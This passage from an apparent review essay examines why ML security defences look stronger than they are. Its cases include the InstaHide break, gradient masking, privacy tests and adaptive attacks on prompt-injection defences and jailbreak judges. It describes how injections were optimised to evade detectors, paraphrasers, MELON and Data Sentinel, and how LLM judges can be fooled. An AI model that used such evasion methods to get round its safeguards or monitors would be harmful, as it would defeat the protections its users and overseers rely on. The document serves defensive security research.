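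$$\tilde x=\sigma\circ\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lambda_jx_j.$$

The $\lambda_j$ are random proportions that add up to 1, $\sigma$ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, and $\circ$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. In the more secure version, one of the other images is private and the remaining $k-2$ come from a large public collection. The hospital makes a new blend and pattern for each pass through the data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy fell only from about 95% to 91%, while a method based on differential privacy reached 72%.

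Huang and colleagues argued that an attacker would have to identify the public images in the blend. With about $10^7$ images to choose from, this would take $10^{7(k-2)}$ attempts, or $10^{14}$ when $k=4$. Guessing the sign pattern instead would take $2^d$ attempts for an image with $d$ pixel values. They related the search to a problem that is hard in the worst case, but noted that real images are not the worst case. They also tried several attacks, including a neural network trained to restore the flipped signs, which restored only about half of them. They conjectured that an attacker would find it hard even to tell which disguised images came from the same original, and released a set of disguised images as a challenge.

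Huang and colleagues' own paper contained a reason to distrust the count of attempts. They broke a version that blended images without flipping signs, by comparing each public image with the blend separately. This took roughly $Nk$ steps for $N$ public images, whereas the most obvious attack would search $N^{k-1}$ combinations of them. For $N=10^7$ and $k=4$, that is $4\times10^7$ steps instead of $10^{21}$.

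In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) found a similar shortcut for the full scheme. They took the absolute value of every pixel, which made the sign flips irrelevant. They then trained a neural network to judge whether two disguised images shared an original, a task Huang and colleagues had conjectured to be hard. This let them group the disguised images by original and solve a system of equations for each group. From the challenge's 5,000 disguised images, they recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private originals.

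Huang and colleagues had expected attacks that average many versions of an image to work only on very small collections. A second attack avoids this limit if the attacker has the public images. It needs only one disguised version of an image and takes time proportional to the amount of data, though it fails in a small share of cases. Carlini and colleagues also found that using more images in each blend made their main attack stronger.

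They also proved that no scheme of this type can give privacy as strong as cryptography does. Suppose a model trained on the disguised data is right at least 51% of the time on a non-trivial task. An attacker can then choose two data sets of $n$ records that differ in a single record, and have the defender disguise one of them. The attacker's chance of correctly guessing which one was disguised exceeds one half by an amount of order $1/n$. This advantage is tiny for a large data set, so a hospital would worry much more about the recovered pictures than about the theorem.

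Huang and colleagues later added a note that their security analysis might need revision. They had claimed only that recovering the images would be difficult, not that InstaHide was as strong as standard encryption, but even that weaker claim proved false. They deserve credit for the challenge, which gave outsiders a clear target and let them settle the question quickly.

### Image classifiers and hidden gradients

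Most research on image classifiers relied on experiments more than arguments, but researchers often tested defences with attacks that took no account of them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-examined ten methods for detecting pictures that an attacker has altered. Each method assumed that altered pictures differ measurably from natural ones. For example, the classifier's answers for altered pictures might vary more when parts of the network are switched off at random. Several methods did well against attacks designed only to fool the classifier. Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to evade the detector as well, and defeated all ten methods.

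One of the apparent successes was an accident of the test data. The detector looked at components of the picture that hardly vary in natural images, and its designers tested it on handwritten digits with plain black borders. Existing attacks disturbed the border pixels, which made them easy to detect, but this had little to do with altered pictures in general. The method that switched off parts of the network was a more genuine partial success, because it forced the attacker to make larger changes.

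A defence can also pass a test through gradient masking, which disables the attack without making the model robust.

Suppose a classifier sees one pixel $z$, computes the score $h(z)=2z-1$, and answers "cat" when the score is positive. The defender first rounds the pixel to the nearest tenth, arguing that this removes small changes. A pixel of 0.56 becomes 0.6 and scores 0.2, so the answer is "cat". Changing 0.56 very slightly leaves the rounded value at 0.6, so the gradient of the defended classifier is exactly zero. A gradient-based attack therefore never changes the pixel, and the tester records an attack success rate of 0%. But an attacker allowed to change the pixel by up to 0.12 could have lowered it to 0.44, which rounds to 0.4 and scores −0.2. The attacker can find this change by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. The slope of $h$ is 2, so making the pixel darker lowers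 the score.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used essentially this trick in 2018 against defences that break the gradient with a step like rounding. Other defences transform the picture at random, so each gradient points in a slightly different direction. For these, they averaged the gradient over many transformations. Still other defences pass the picture through a very long computation, which can make the gradient vanish or grow out of control. For these, they rewrote the problem in terms of variables that avoid this. Seven of the nine defences they studied relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly.

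The remaining two defences used adversarial training. The stronger one had no proof behind it either, yet it still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack, so a defence without a proof does not necessarily fail. But its designers had searched for strong attacks at every step of training, and in that sense had tested it adaptively from the start. Testing a finished defence adaptively is not always enough, since Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen defences whose designers had tried this.

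### Privacy defences and the most exposed records

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading* (2024), Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr report a different weakness in tests of privacy defences. These tests usually measure membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on a cancer clinic's files, the answer alone would reveal something private.

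Testers often reported the attacker's average accuracy over all records. Suppose that a model learned from 10,000 records, and that a defence hides 9,900 of them perfectly and exposes the other 100 completely. The attacker can only guess about the hidden records, so their average accuracy is

$$0.99\times50\%+0.01\times100\%=50.5\%.$$

The defence leaves 100 people with no privacy, but it looks almost perfect on average because guessing about every record would give 50%. Those 100 will tend to be people with unusual records, because a model can learn an ordinary record's pattern from many similar ones but may have to memorise an odd one.

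Aerni and colleagues tested five defences that had no formal guarantee. They added unusual records, such as mislabelled pictures, to the training data and measured how often a strong attacker could identify these records as training data with very few false positives. Earlier tests had underestimated the defences' leakage by a factor of about ten.

The study also compared the five defences with a standard method of differentially private training, which adds noise. The noise was set low enough to keep the model accurate, which made the formal guarantee meaningless. None of the five defences offered a better balance of accuracy and privacy. The provable method was the better choice here even without a meaningful guarantee, although designers usually justify informal defences by saying that provable methods reduce accuracy too much.

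### Eight defences against prompt injection

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) built versions of eight defences and attacked each one in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Three try to detect injections, using a trained classifier, a language model that answers yes or no, or a filter for improbable text. Four change what the agent reads, by warning it about outside commands, putting marks around outside text, repeating the user's request afterwards, or paraphrasing the outside text. The last retrains the agent on attacks that had failed.

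The reasoning behind these defences is plausible. For example, automated attacks often add a string that looks like gibberish but that a search has optimised to steer the model. A filter for improbable text should detect the string, and paraphrasing should destroy it.

The researchers used 100 test cases, half involving a directly harmful action and half data theft. Without a defence, plain injections succeeded in 56% of cases against an agent built on Vicuna-7B and in 9% against one built on Llama3-8B. Most of the defences lowered these rates. Retraining, for instance, reduced the rate for the Vicuna-7B agent to 12%.

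The adaptive attacker had full access to the agent and the defence. Against the detectors, Zhan and colleagues looked for a string that minimised

$$\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{detect}}.$$

The first term is small when the agent is likely to use the tool the attacker wants, the second is small when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The trained classifier had caught 61% of the plain injections, but only 1% of the optimised ones against the first agent and 10% against the second. Carlini and Wagner had defeated the ten image detectors in much the same way eight years earlier.

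Zhan and colleagues evaded the filter for improbable text by choosing words that fitted together more naturally, which raised the attack's success rate from 24% to 76% on the first agent and from 22% to 61% on the second. They countered paraphrasing by adding a second string that led the paraphraser to reproduce the original attack string, which raised the rates from 53% to 79% and from 8% to 54%. The adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences tested on the first agent and the six tested on the second.

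These rates are higher than those for plain injections without any defence, but the optimised strings are a stronger attack, so the comparison doesn't show that the defences made things worse. Zhan and colleagues tested each defence alone, on two small models, against an attacker who could read everything. Few real attackers have that much access to a commercial agent.

### Twelve defences and five hundred attackers

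Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025. It covers stronger models and gives most of its attackers less access. The researchers attacked twelve defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The paper is also on the programme of the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

In all their attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes text, scores the result and uses the best attempts to write new ones. In the search attack, one language model writes the new attempts and another scores them from 1 to 10, with at most 800 queries to the target. The reinforcement learning attack also updates the attacking model's weights based on the results, and the model has the method section of the paper that proposed the defence from the start. The researchers used an older gradient attack on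 only one defence, because they consider such attacks unreliable on language models.

The table gives the highest automated-attack success rate that the paper highlights for each defence. The rates for the filters come from agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Approach | Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
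| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent's model to resist injections | 96% |
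| Filtering | Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 94% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model that reads the text can still repeat a secret key | Every case tested |
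| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent a second time on another task and compares its actions | 95% |

The attack success rate against spotlighting rose from 1% with a fixed attack to over 95% with an adaptive one, which appears to be the largest reversal. But the 1% was measured with spotlighting added to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained specifically to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time without spotlighting and 28% with it. A fixed test on an ordinary model would have been enough to show that spotlighting did very little there.

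When an agent has read untrusted text, MELON runs it again with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise that text. If the agent takes the same action both times, the text probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time on one model without any knowledge of this design, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the first run. When the researchers told the attacker how MELON works, it soon wrote injections telling the agent to take the harmful action only if it was not summarising. The success rate rose to 95%, so keeping the design secret had given some protection, but not much.

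Data Sentinel also assumes that an injection will disrupt whatever else the model is doing. The successful attack avoided this disruption by redefining the terms of the user's task, so that the model carried out the attacker's task while appearing to do the user's.

Automated attackers also sometimes exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, the attacking model could earn a high score by repeating a phrase many times, since language models tend to repeat phrases that recur in their input. The researchers therefore checked every successful attack by hand.

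They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, using ten models and five defences. Participants could watch the agent work and revise their text after each attempt, but nobody told them which defence they faced, if any. According to the paper, every challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

The researchers could compare the contest with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while the participants collectively succeeded on all 29. A developer who had run only the automated attack would therefore have missed weaknesses in nearly a third of the cases. The comparison doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program, because up to several hundred people worked on each combination while the search was run only once. Only three participants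 attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

### Selection, budgets and casual attackers

Supporters of informal analysis can object that this record is biased, because researchers who attack defences choose targets they expect to break and seldom publish their failures. A list of broken defences may therefore be weak evidence about defences in general.

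The objection about choosing easy targets has some force against most of these studies. *The Attacker Moves Second* left out CaMeL and similar systems that plan before they read, because the attack would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That was reasonable, but the failure of all twelve defences it tested is therefore not a failure rate for all defences against prompt injection. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner left little room for choosing easy targets, because they took all the defences at one conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full access and had no proof. Seven of the nine failed. If those nine were a random sample of similar proposals, a 95% confidence interval for the share that would fail is 40% to 97%. Even at a 40% failure rate, it would be unwise to trust such a proposal without an adaptive test.

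Another objection is that the attackers had unlimited resources. *The Attacker Moves Second* set out to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. In practice, the attacks often needed few queries. Successful searches typically took 14 queries against spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20 against MELON and 46 against PIGuard. The objection is stronger when applied to the attackers' access. Against filters, the search could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider attacking somebody else's email assistant normally could not see.

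Readers also cannot use these figures to rank the defences, because the tasks and attacks differ. The researchers followed each defence's original test where they could and chose whichever attack seemed most promising. The results also depend heavily on the underlying model. Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini, but on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini it reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. The researchers expect that a larger budget would close this gap, but they did not test it.

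A broken defence may still stop casual attackers, and the researchers recommend filters for this purpose. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON both reduced the success rate of the fixed attack from 30% to zero, while PromptGuard reduced it only to 26%. PIGuard and MELON also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 74% with no defence to 39% with PIGuard and 58% with MELON.

Many of the contest's participants were inexperienced, but their success rates may not be a reliable guide to how well the defences stop casual attackers. On five of six models, participants had a higher success rate with PromptGuard than without it. A filter that can only block text should not help an attacker, so the difference probably reflects who attempted each challenge and what they had already learned. The same factors may partly explain why no more than 2.4% of submissions against MELON succeeded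 on any model.

None of this proves that the next informally analysed defence will fail. It does show how little a good score against fixed attacks should change anyone's mind. Suppose that one new proposal in five would withstand adaptive attacks. Suppose also that all of these pass a fixed test, and that 90% of the weak proposals pass it too, because designers keep adjusting a defence until it does. Among the proposals that pass, the share that would withstand adaptive attacks is

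$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times0.9}\approx22\%.$$

The test has raised the probability from 20% to 22%. These numbers are invented, but the second assumption is consistent with the evidence: most of the twelve defences had reported near-zero attack success rates before attacks broke them. Readers would learn more from a fixed test if weak defences often failed it and their designers published those failures.

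## How far a systematic evaluation can be trusted

A defence can be broken even after its designers have attacked it adaptively, as the guidance recommends, rather than only running a fixed test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences for image classifiers, almost all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks by their designers. By their account, hardly any designers ran such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They still got past all thirteen defences, and reduced most of the defended classifiers to the accuracy of an ordinary model. They sent their results to the designers, and every team agreed that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

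Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences that leading conferences had accepted and that illustrated different ideas, and they reported on all of them. If the thirteen were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that at least 79% of similar proposals would fail. The sample was not quite random, but no one picked the defences after seeing which ones broke.

### Adaptive tests that missed the attack

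The successful attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the attacks the designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was how people carried out evaluations. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. Papers about breaking defences had encouraged this, because they usually leave out the failed attempts that led to the final attack.

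One common mistake was to use the right technique with the wrong objective. A defence called The Odds are Odd tries to detect altered pictures by adding random noise to them. It assumes that noise hardly affects the classifier's answer for a natural picture but changes it a good deal for an altered one. Let $z_y(x)$ be the classifier's score for the class it chose and $z_i(x)$ its score for another class. The detector raises an alarm when, for some class $i$, the following sum is too large:

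$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z_i(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big]}_{s_1}+\underbrace{z_y(x)-z_i(x)}_{s_2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the noise. The first term is large when noise pushes the picture into another class, and the second is large when the classifier is very confident. The detector raises an alarm when the sum is above 3. The invented numbers below show how different attacks affect the sum.

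| Picture | Scores $z_y$, $z_i$ | Average scores with noise | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10, 2 | 9, 3 | −6 | 8 | 2 |
| Altered to make the classifier as confident as possible | 30, 2 | 16, 6 | −10 | 28 | 18 |
| Altered as little as possible | 6.1, 6 | 4, 8 | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Altered to copy a natural picture's scores | 10, 2 | 9, 3 | −6 | 8 | 2 |

The designers had tried an adaptive attack that averaged over the noise. This reduced $s_1$, but the attack still aimed for the highest possible confidence, so it could be detected from $s_2$. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture so that its scores matched those of a natural picture from another class. The designers had reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. The detector caught 17% of the new ones, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise. Every altered picture still fooled the classifier.

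Designers also assumed that an attack with gradients must be stronger than one without. The defence k-Winners-Take-All was designed to mask gradients. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture changes which values are kept, so the scores jump and the gradient at any one point is useless to an attacker. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the general slope from 20,000 random points around each picture and followed it, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The model would have been more robust with adversarial training alone.

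Complicated defences were particularly hard for their own designers to test. One combined three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector, and an attack on all of these at once tends to get stuck. The designers' attacks could not bring accuracy on handwritten digits down to zero even when allowed to turn any picture solid grey, a kind of result listed in the 2019 checklist as a sign of a faulty attack. Tramèr and colleagues advise looking for the one or two components that matter and attacking only those. In another defence, the important component was a step that computed $\log(e^{y})$, which equals $y$, so its only effect was to make the gradients numerically unstable. Removing it broke the defence.

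Other evaluations maximised a quantity that did not track whether an attack succeeded, so even a perfect search could have missed a working attack.

When their attacks fail, designers also have less incentive to keep trying than someone who wants to break the defence. An adaptive evaluation by the designers is better evidence than a fixed test, but its value still depends heavily on how hard they tried to break their own defence.

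### Standard attacks and public rankings

One response is to use a standard set of attacks instead of letting a defence's designers choose them. In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, the suite of four attacks mentioned earlier, which runs without tuning for each defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard from the same year, uses it to compare image classifiers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, by Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, describes how such leaderboards also excluded defences that were hard to evaluate, such as those with random steps or steps that have no usable gradient. Excluding these defences made the rankings more reliable but narrowed what they covered.

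*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, though it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures and does not protect against types of change it was not trained on. The paper finds no defence that is scalable, provable and robust in practice all at once. Standard tests have at least helped researchers agree on which defences are worth using as a baseline.

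A fixed suite works less well once designers start building for it. Suppose a team tries twenty variants of a worthless defence, and each has a 10% chance of disrupting the suite by accident. The chance that at least one variant gets a good score is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx88\%.$$

An honest team can still produce a misleading evaluation by keeping the variant that scores best. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares a final adaptive attack to measuring a model on test data, which is informative only if the developers have not used that data to make choices. If they change the defence after the attack, they need a new attack that takes the change into account.

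*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) measured how much AutoAttack misses. Its tool, A³, searches for the combination of reusable parts from earlier adaptive attacks that works best against a given defence. On 10 of 24 defended models, A³ found between 3.0% and 50.8% more altered pictures that fooled the model than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, it did about as well or slightly better. AutoAttack's scores were therefore roughly right for many of these defences and badly wrong for some, and there was no way to tell which from the scores alone.

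A³ also weakens a claim by Tramèr and colleagues, who wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. A search over many strategies can automate part of the work, especially since they found that the necessary tools already existed. Such a search is less likely to detect that a step in the code does nothing.

The attacks also need testing. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks, in over 800 configurations, and found that very few consistently beat the rest. It gives every attack the same budget of queries and gradient computations. For each model and each size of alteration, it records the lowest accuracy to which any attack reduced the model. An attack scores 100% if it matches this result at every size, and less the further it falls short.

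AutoAttack uses versions of an attack called APGD. According to Cinà and colleagues, APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. The difference came from details such as the number of restarts and the quantity the attack maximised. A tester could choose a respected attack, follow the procedure and still run a poor test because of the library they had installed.

AttackBench can only compare attacks with each other. If every attack in the collection fails against a defence because of masked gradients, the best known result is wrong, and a useless attack can get a perfect score on that model. AttackBench is a good way to choose an attack for ordinary models, but testing a new defence may still require an attack that nobody has written.

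### What zero successes can show

Even a well-chosen attack gives only a limited amount of evidence when it fails. Suppose testers run $n$ independent trials and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$, so

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. It applies only to attacks sampled in the same way as those in the test. If an attacker thinks of a new method, we can learn little about it from trials of the old one, however many we run.

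The trials also have to be independent. If testers make 300 prompts by lightly editing ten templates, and all versions of a template succeed or fail together, they have effectively run only ten trials, and the bound is about 26%.

A rate of 1% may sound safe, but attackers can usually try again. If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

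$$1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%.$$

To keep that chance below 1%, a defender would need to hold the attack success rate to about 0.01% per attempt. Supporting that claim would take about 30,000 trials without a successful attack. One of the thirteen image defences used random sampling that made it misclassify an unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, an attacker who sent the same unaltered picture 45 times would have a 90% chance of at least one misclassification.

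An average attack success rate of 1% can also describe two different systems. In one, each attempt has a 1% chance of success against any user's assistant. In the other, every attempt succeeds against 1% of assistants and none succeeds against the rest. An attacker who tries 100 times against one randomly chosen assistant has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the first system and a 1% chance in the second. A test with one attempt per case cannot distinguish the two systems, so testers need to attack each case repeatedly as well as test many cases.

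Researchers often omit even simple statistics. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of language model evaluation, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend specifying the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise a tester can stop early, and readers may compare a rate after one attempt with a rate after fifty as if the two measured the same thing.

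### Rounds, computing and cases

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tests attackers that can retry. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another, receives the reply and revises its attack, for up to 15 rounds. The defending model has no memory of earlier rounds. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded in the first round, and between 8.3% and 19.0% succeeded when all 15 rounds were counted.

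Some of this increase would have occurred even if the attackers had learned nothing. At a 1% success rate per round, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. The benchmark shows that one-round tests understate the danger, but only a comparison with 15 fresh first attempts would show how much the attackers gained from reading the replies.

Jain and colleagues used three attacking models, which together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone. Overall scores also hid large differences between the defenders. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates of 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The researchers released 945 transcripts, which works out at 15 per defender in each scenario, so the confidence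 interval for Opus's 60% is wide (36% to 80%), though it does not overlap with GPT-5.4's (1% to 30%). A developer choosing a model for a particular task would learn more from the relevant scenario than from the average.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs. If one model fails on the first jailbreak and another only on the tenth, a test with ten attempts gives a 100% attack success rate for both. The paper instead plots the success rate against the number of arithmetic operations the attack has used, which revives the idea of a work factor and quantifies it.

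Their results show that a single success rate can be misleading. On one model without safety training, a gradient attack and a set of ready-made jailbreak templates both succeeded on every request within ten attempts, but the gradient attack needed 6.4 times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate. In another comparison, extra safety training reduced the success rate of a prompt-rewriting attack from 98% to 75% but raised that of the gradient attack from 36% to 67%. A developer who ran only the prompt-rewriting attack would have reported an improvement.

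The amount of computing an attack needs is an imperfect measure of security. When Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small model with one about 15 times larger, the gradient attack needed 20 times as much computing to reach 50%. Most of that increase comes from the larger model needing more computing per attempt, not from its resisting more attempts. An attacker who has to run the model does need the extra computing, but templates require no such search, and the computing they needed rose only 2.8 times. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested no attacks designed against a particular defence, so a skilled attacker might need less computing than the study reports.

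The evaluation of RETA, a recent defence against prompt injection, is more careful but still leaves uncertainty. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to check, before using a tool, whether the action follows from the user's request. They generate the training attacks with a model rewarded for finding new strategies, because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever worked first. They test RETA on 40 cases in which the undefended agent was vulnerable, using six adaptive attacks that could observe the agent's behaviour but not its internals.

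With the defence, the attacks succeeded on average in 2.92% of cases against one model and 3.75% against another, compared with 32.1% and 14.2% without it. The most successful single attack worked in 3 of 40 cases (7.5%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 20%. The 2.92% average is 7 successes in 240 runs. Since one attack accounts for 3 of those, an attacker who tried all six attacks would have succeeded in between 3 and 7 of the 40 cases (7.5% to 17.5%), a range that describes the risk better than the average does.

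The same arithmetic affects the comparison with MetaSecAlign, the strongest earlier defence in the study. On the first model, attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign in 12.5% of runs, so RETA was clearly better. On the second, the counts were 9 and 12 successes in 240 runs, a difference too small to mean much.

He and colleagues report that the highest attack success rate against each defence rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points when they switched from fixed attacks to adaptive ones. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on the 40 vulnerable cases, so some of the rise may come from the choice of cases.

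The researchers report that RETA's agent sometimes writes that an instruction is untrustworthy and then carries it out anyway. None of the six general-purpose attacks was built to exploit this weakness, but the history of the thirteen image defences suggests that an attacker who studied RETA closely would target it first.

### Why language models make evaluation harder

All these protocols assume that testers can tell when an attack has succeeded. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that this is often unclear with language models. They say problems in adversarial ML have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of research may produce little real progress.

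It is harder to judge whether a jailbreak has succeeded than whether an image classifier has mistaken a cat for a dog, because a jailbreak succeeds if the model produces something "harmful", which has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues point out that even people may be unable to tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work, unless they are experts. It is also unclear what counts as an attack. A user who asks the model to repeat a harmful sentence will get harmful text, but has not discovered anything interesting.

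There is no natural limit on what an attacker can input to a language model. Researchers working on images could agree to let the attacker change each pixel by a small amount, which was an artificial limit but let everyone work on the same problem. A jailbreak can be a story, a long conversation or a string of nonsense, and some studies also let the attacker retrain the model. Because the set of possible inputs is unbounded, testers have no good way to know how much of it they have searched.

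Because testers cannot read thousands of answers, they usually use another language model to judge them. Rando and colleagues describe several faults in these judges. Many count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attacker may be able to fool the judge as well as the model. If a defence uses a filter that resembles the judge, it blocks the answers the judge would have counted and scores almost perfectly, while letting through harmful answers that both miss. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which judges were often only slightly better than random guessing.

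Even a fairly good judge makes low success rates hard to measure. Let $r$ be the real success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is

$$m=t\,r+f\,(1-r).$$

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers ($t=0.9$) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones ($f=0.05$). A perfect defence then appears to fail 5% of the time, and a defence that really fails 2% of the time appears to fail 6.7% of the time, mostly because of the judge's mistakes. If a tester keeps trying until the judge calls an answer harmful, and the judge's mistakes are independent, ten harmless answers have a 40% chance of producing a false success. Testers can catch these by checking the reported successes by hand, but they also need to check some of the failures to find attacks that the judge missed.

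Companies also change their systems without announcing it, so a published success rate may apply to a system that no longer exists. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of a 2023 attack that researchers developed on open models and that also worked on commercial ones. Some of the commercial models soon resisted it, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies had made the models more robust or had added a filter for that attack. They could also no longer repeat the original test.

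### Objections and a proposed remedy

Rando and colleagues discuss several reasons to be less pessimistic. One is that the work looks harder because researchers have moved from artificial problems to real ones. Nobody outside a laboratory cared whether a classifier could withstand tiny changes to pixels, but many people care whether an assistant will help build a weapon. This is a good reason to study the real problems, but it doesn't make the measurements more reliable.

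Some argue that preventing jailbreaks may be easier than classifying pictures, because a model should never explain how to make explosives, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless ones. Others argue that companies can make failures rare enough by surrounding a model with filters and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but say it also prevents outsiders from testing the system properly.

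Newer models seem harder to attack, and the benchmark by Jain and colleagues partly supports this, since almost no attack succeeded in the first round. Rando and colleagues distinguish progress against typical attacks from progress against the worst case. The 60% success rate in one scenario shows that a model can do well against typical attacks and still have serious weaknesses.

Schwinn and colleagues propose that researchers work on simpler problems alongside realistic ones. For example, a test could measure whether an attack gets a model to use a slur, which a program can check by searching for the word, instead of measuring harm in general. Different harms would get separate scores, so a model would not appear less robust just because its developers never tried to stop it from quoting copyrighted text. Studies would mostly use open models that don't change, and companies could give researchers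 access to unchanging versions of closed models.

The most useful suggestion is to train a model to hide a key unless it receives a particular secret input. The tester then knows that some input reveals the key, so an automated attack that fails to find one is too weak. This restores something like the unlimited-attack check that testers use for images. It also removes the need for a judge, because the tester can check directly whether the key appears in the output.

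Schwinn and colleagues also want public leaderboards for language models, which would bring back the risk that designers build systems to score well on the test. They still regard adaptive attacks as essential, but expect fewer outsiders to carry them out. Researchers have broken more than 50 published defences for earlier models, and doing the same for large language models takes much more time and money.

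A defence that does well on a simplified test may still fail in use. Some image classifiers that withstood small pixel changes failed when researchers changed the colours or added a sticker. People also found that putting a harmful request in the past tense could jailbreak many leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Failing a simplified test is more informative, because there is little reason to trust a defence with anything more complicated if it cannot protect a single key.

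For prompt injection, testers can clearly measure whether an attack succeeded without simplifying the problem so much. A program can check whether the agent sent the forbidden email or moved the money, and AgentDojo, which He and colleagues used, runs checks of this kind. Rando and colleagues agree that the attacker's goal is often clear in prompt injection, but they note that the inputs are unbounded, new tasks take a lot of work to build, and the environments are simulated.

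## Whether formal threat models match real attackers and real systems

A proof does not depend on which attacks a tester tries or how well a judge grades the answers, but a system can still be insecure even if the proof is correct. The threat model may not describe real attackers, the program may not satisfy the proof's assumptions, or the proved property may not be the one that matters to users.

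### Small changes and real attackers

Most guarantees for image classifiers, including those from randomised smoothing, assume an attacker who makes small changes to a picture. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that this threat model corresponds to no concrete security concern. They found that well over fifty papers on defences use much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only up to a fixed mathematical distance. Researchers treat this distance as a stand-in for what people would notice.

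Gilmer and colleagues instead asked what real attackers are free to submit, and distinguished five cases.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | Someone illegally streaming a boxing match crops the video to evade a copyright filter |
| Any input that seems normal to people | A banned person disguises their face to get past cameras while guards look on |
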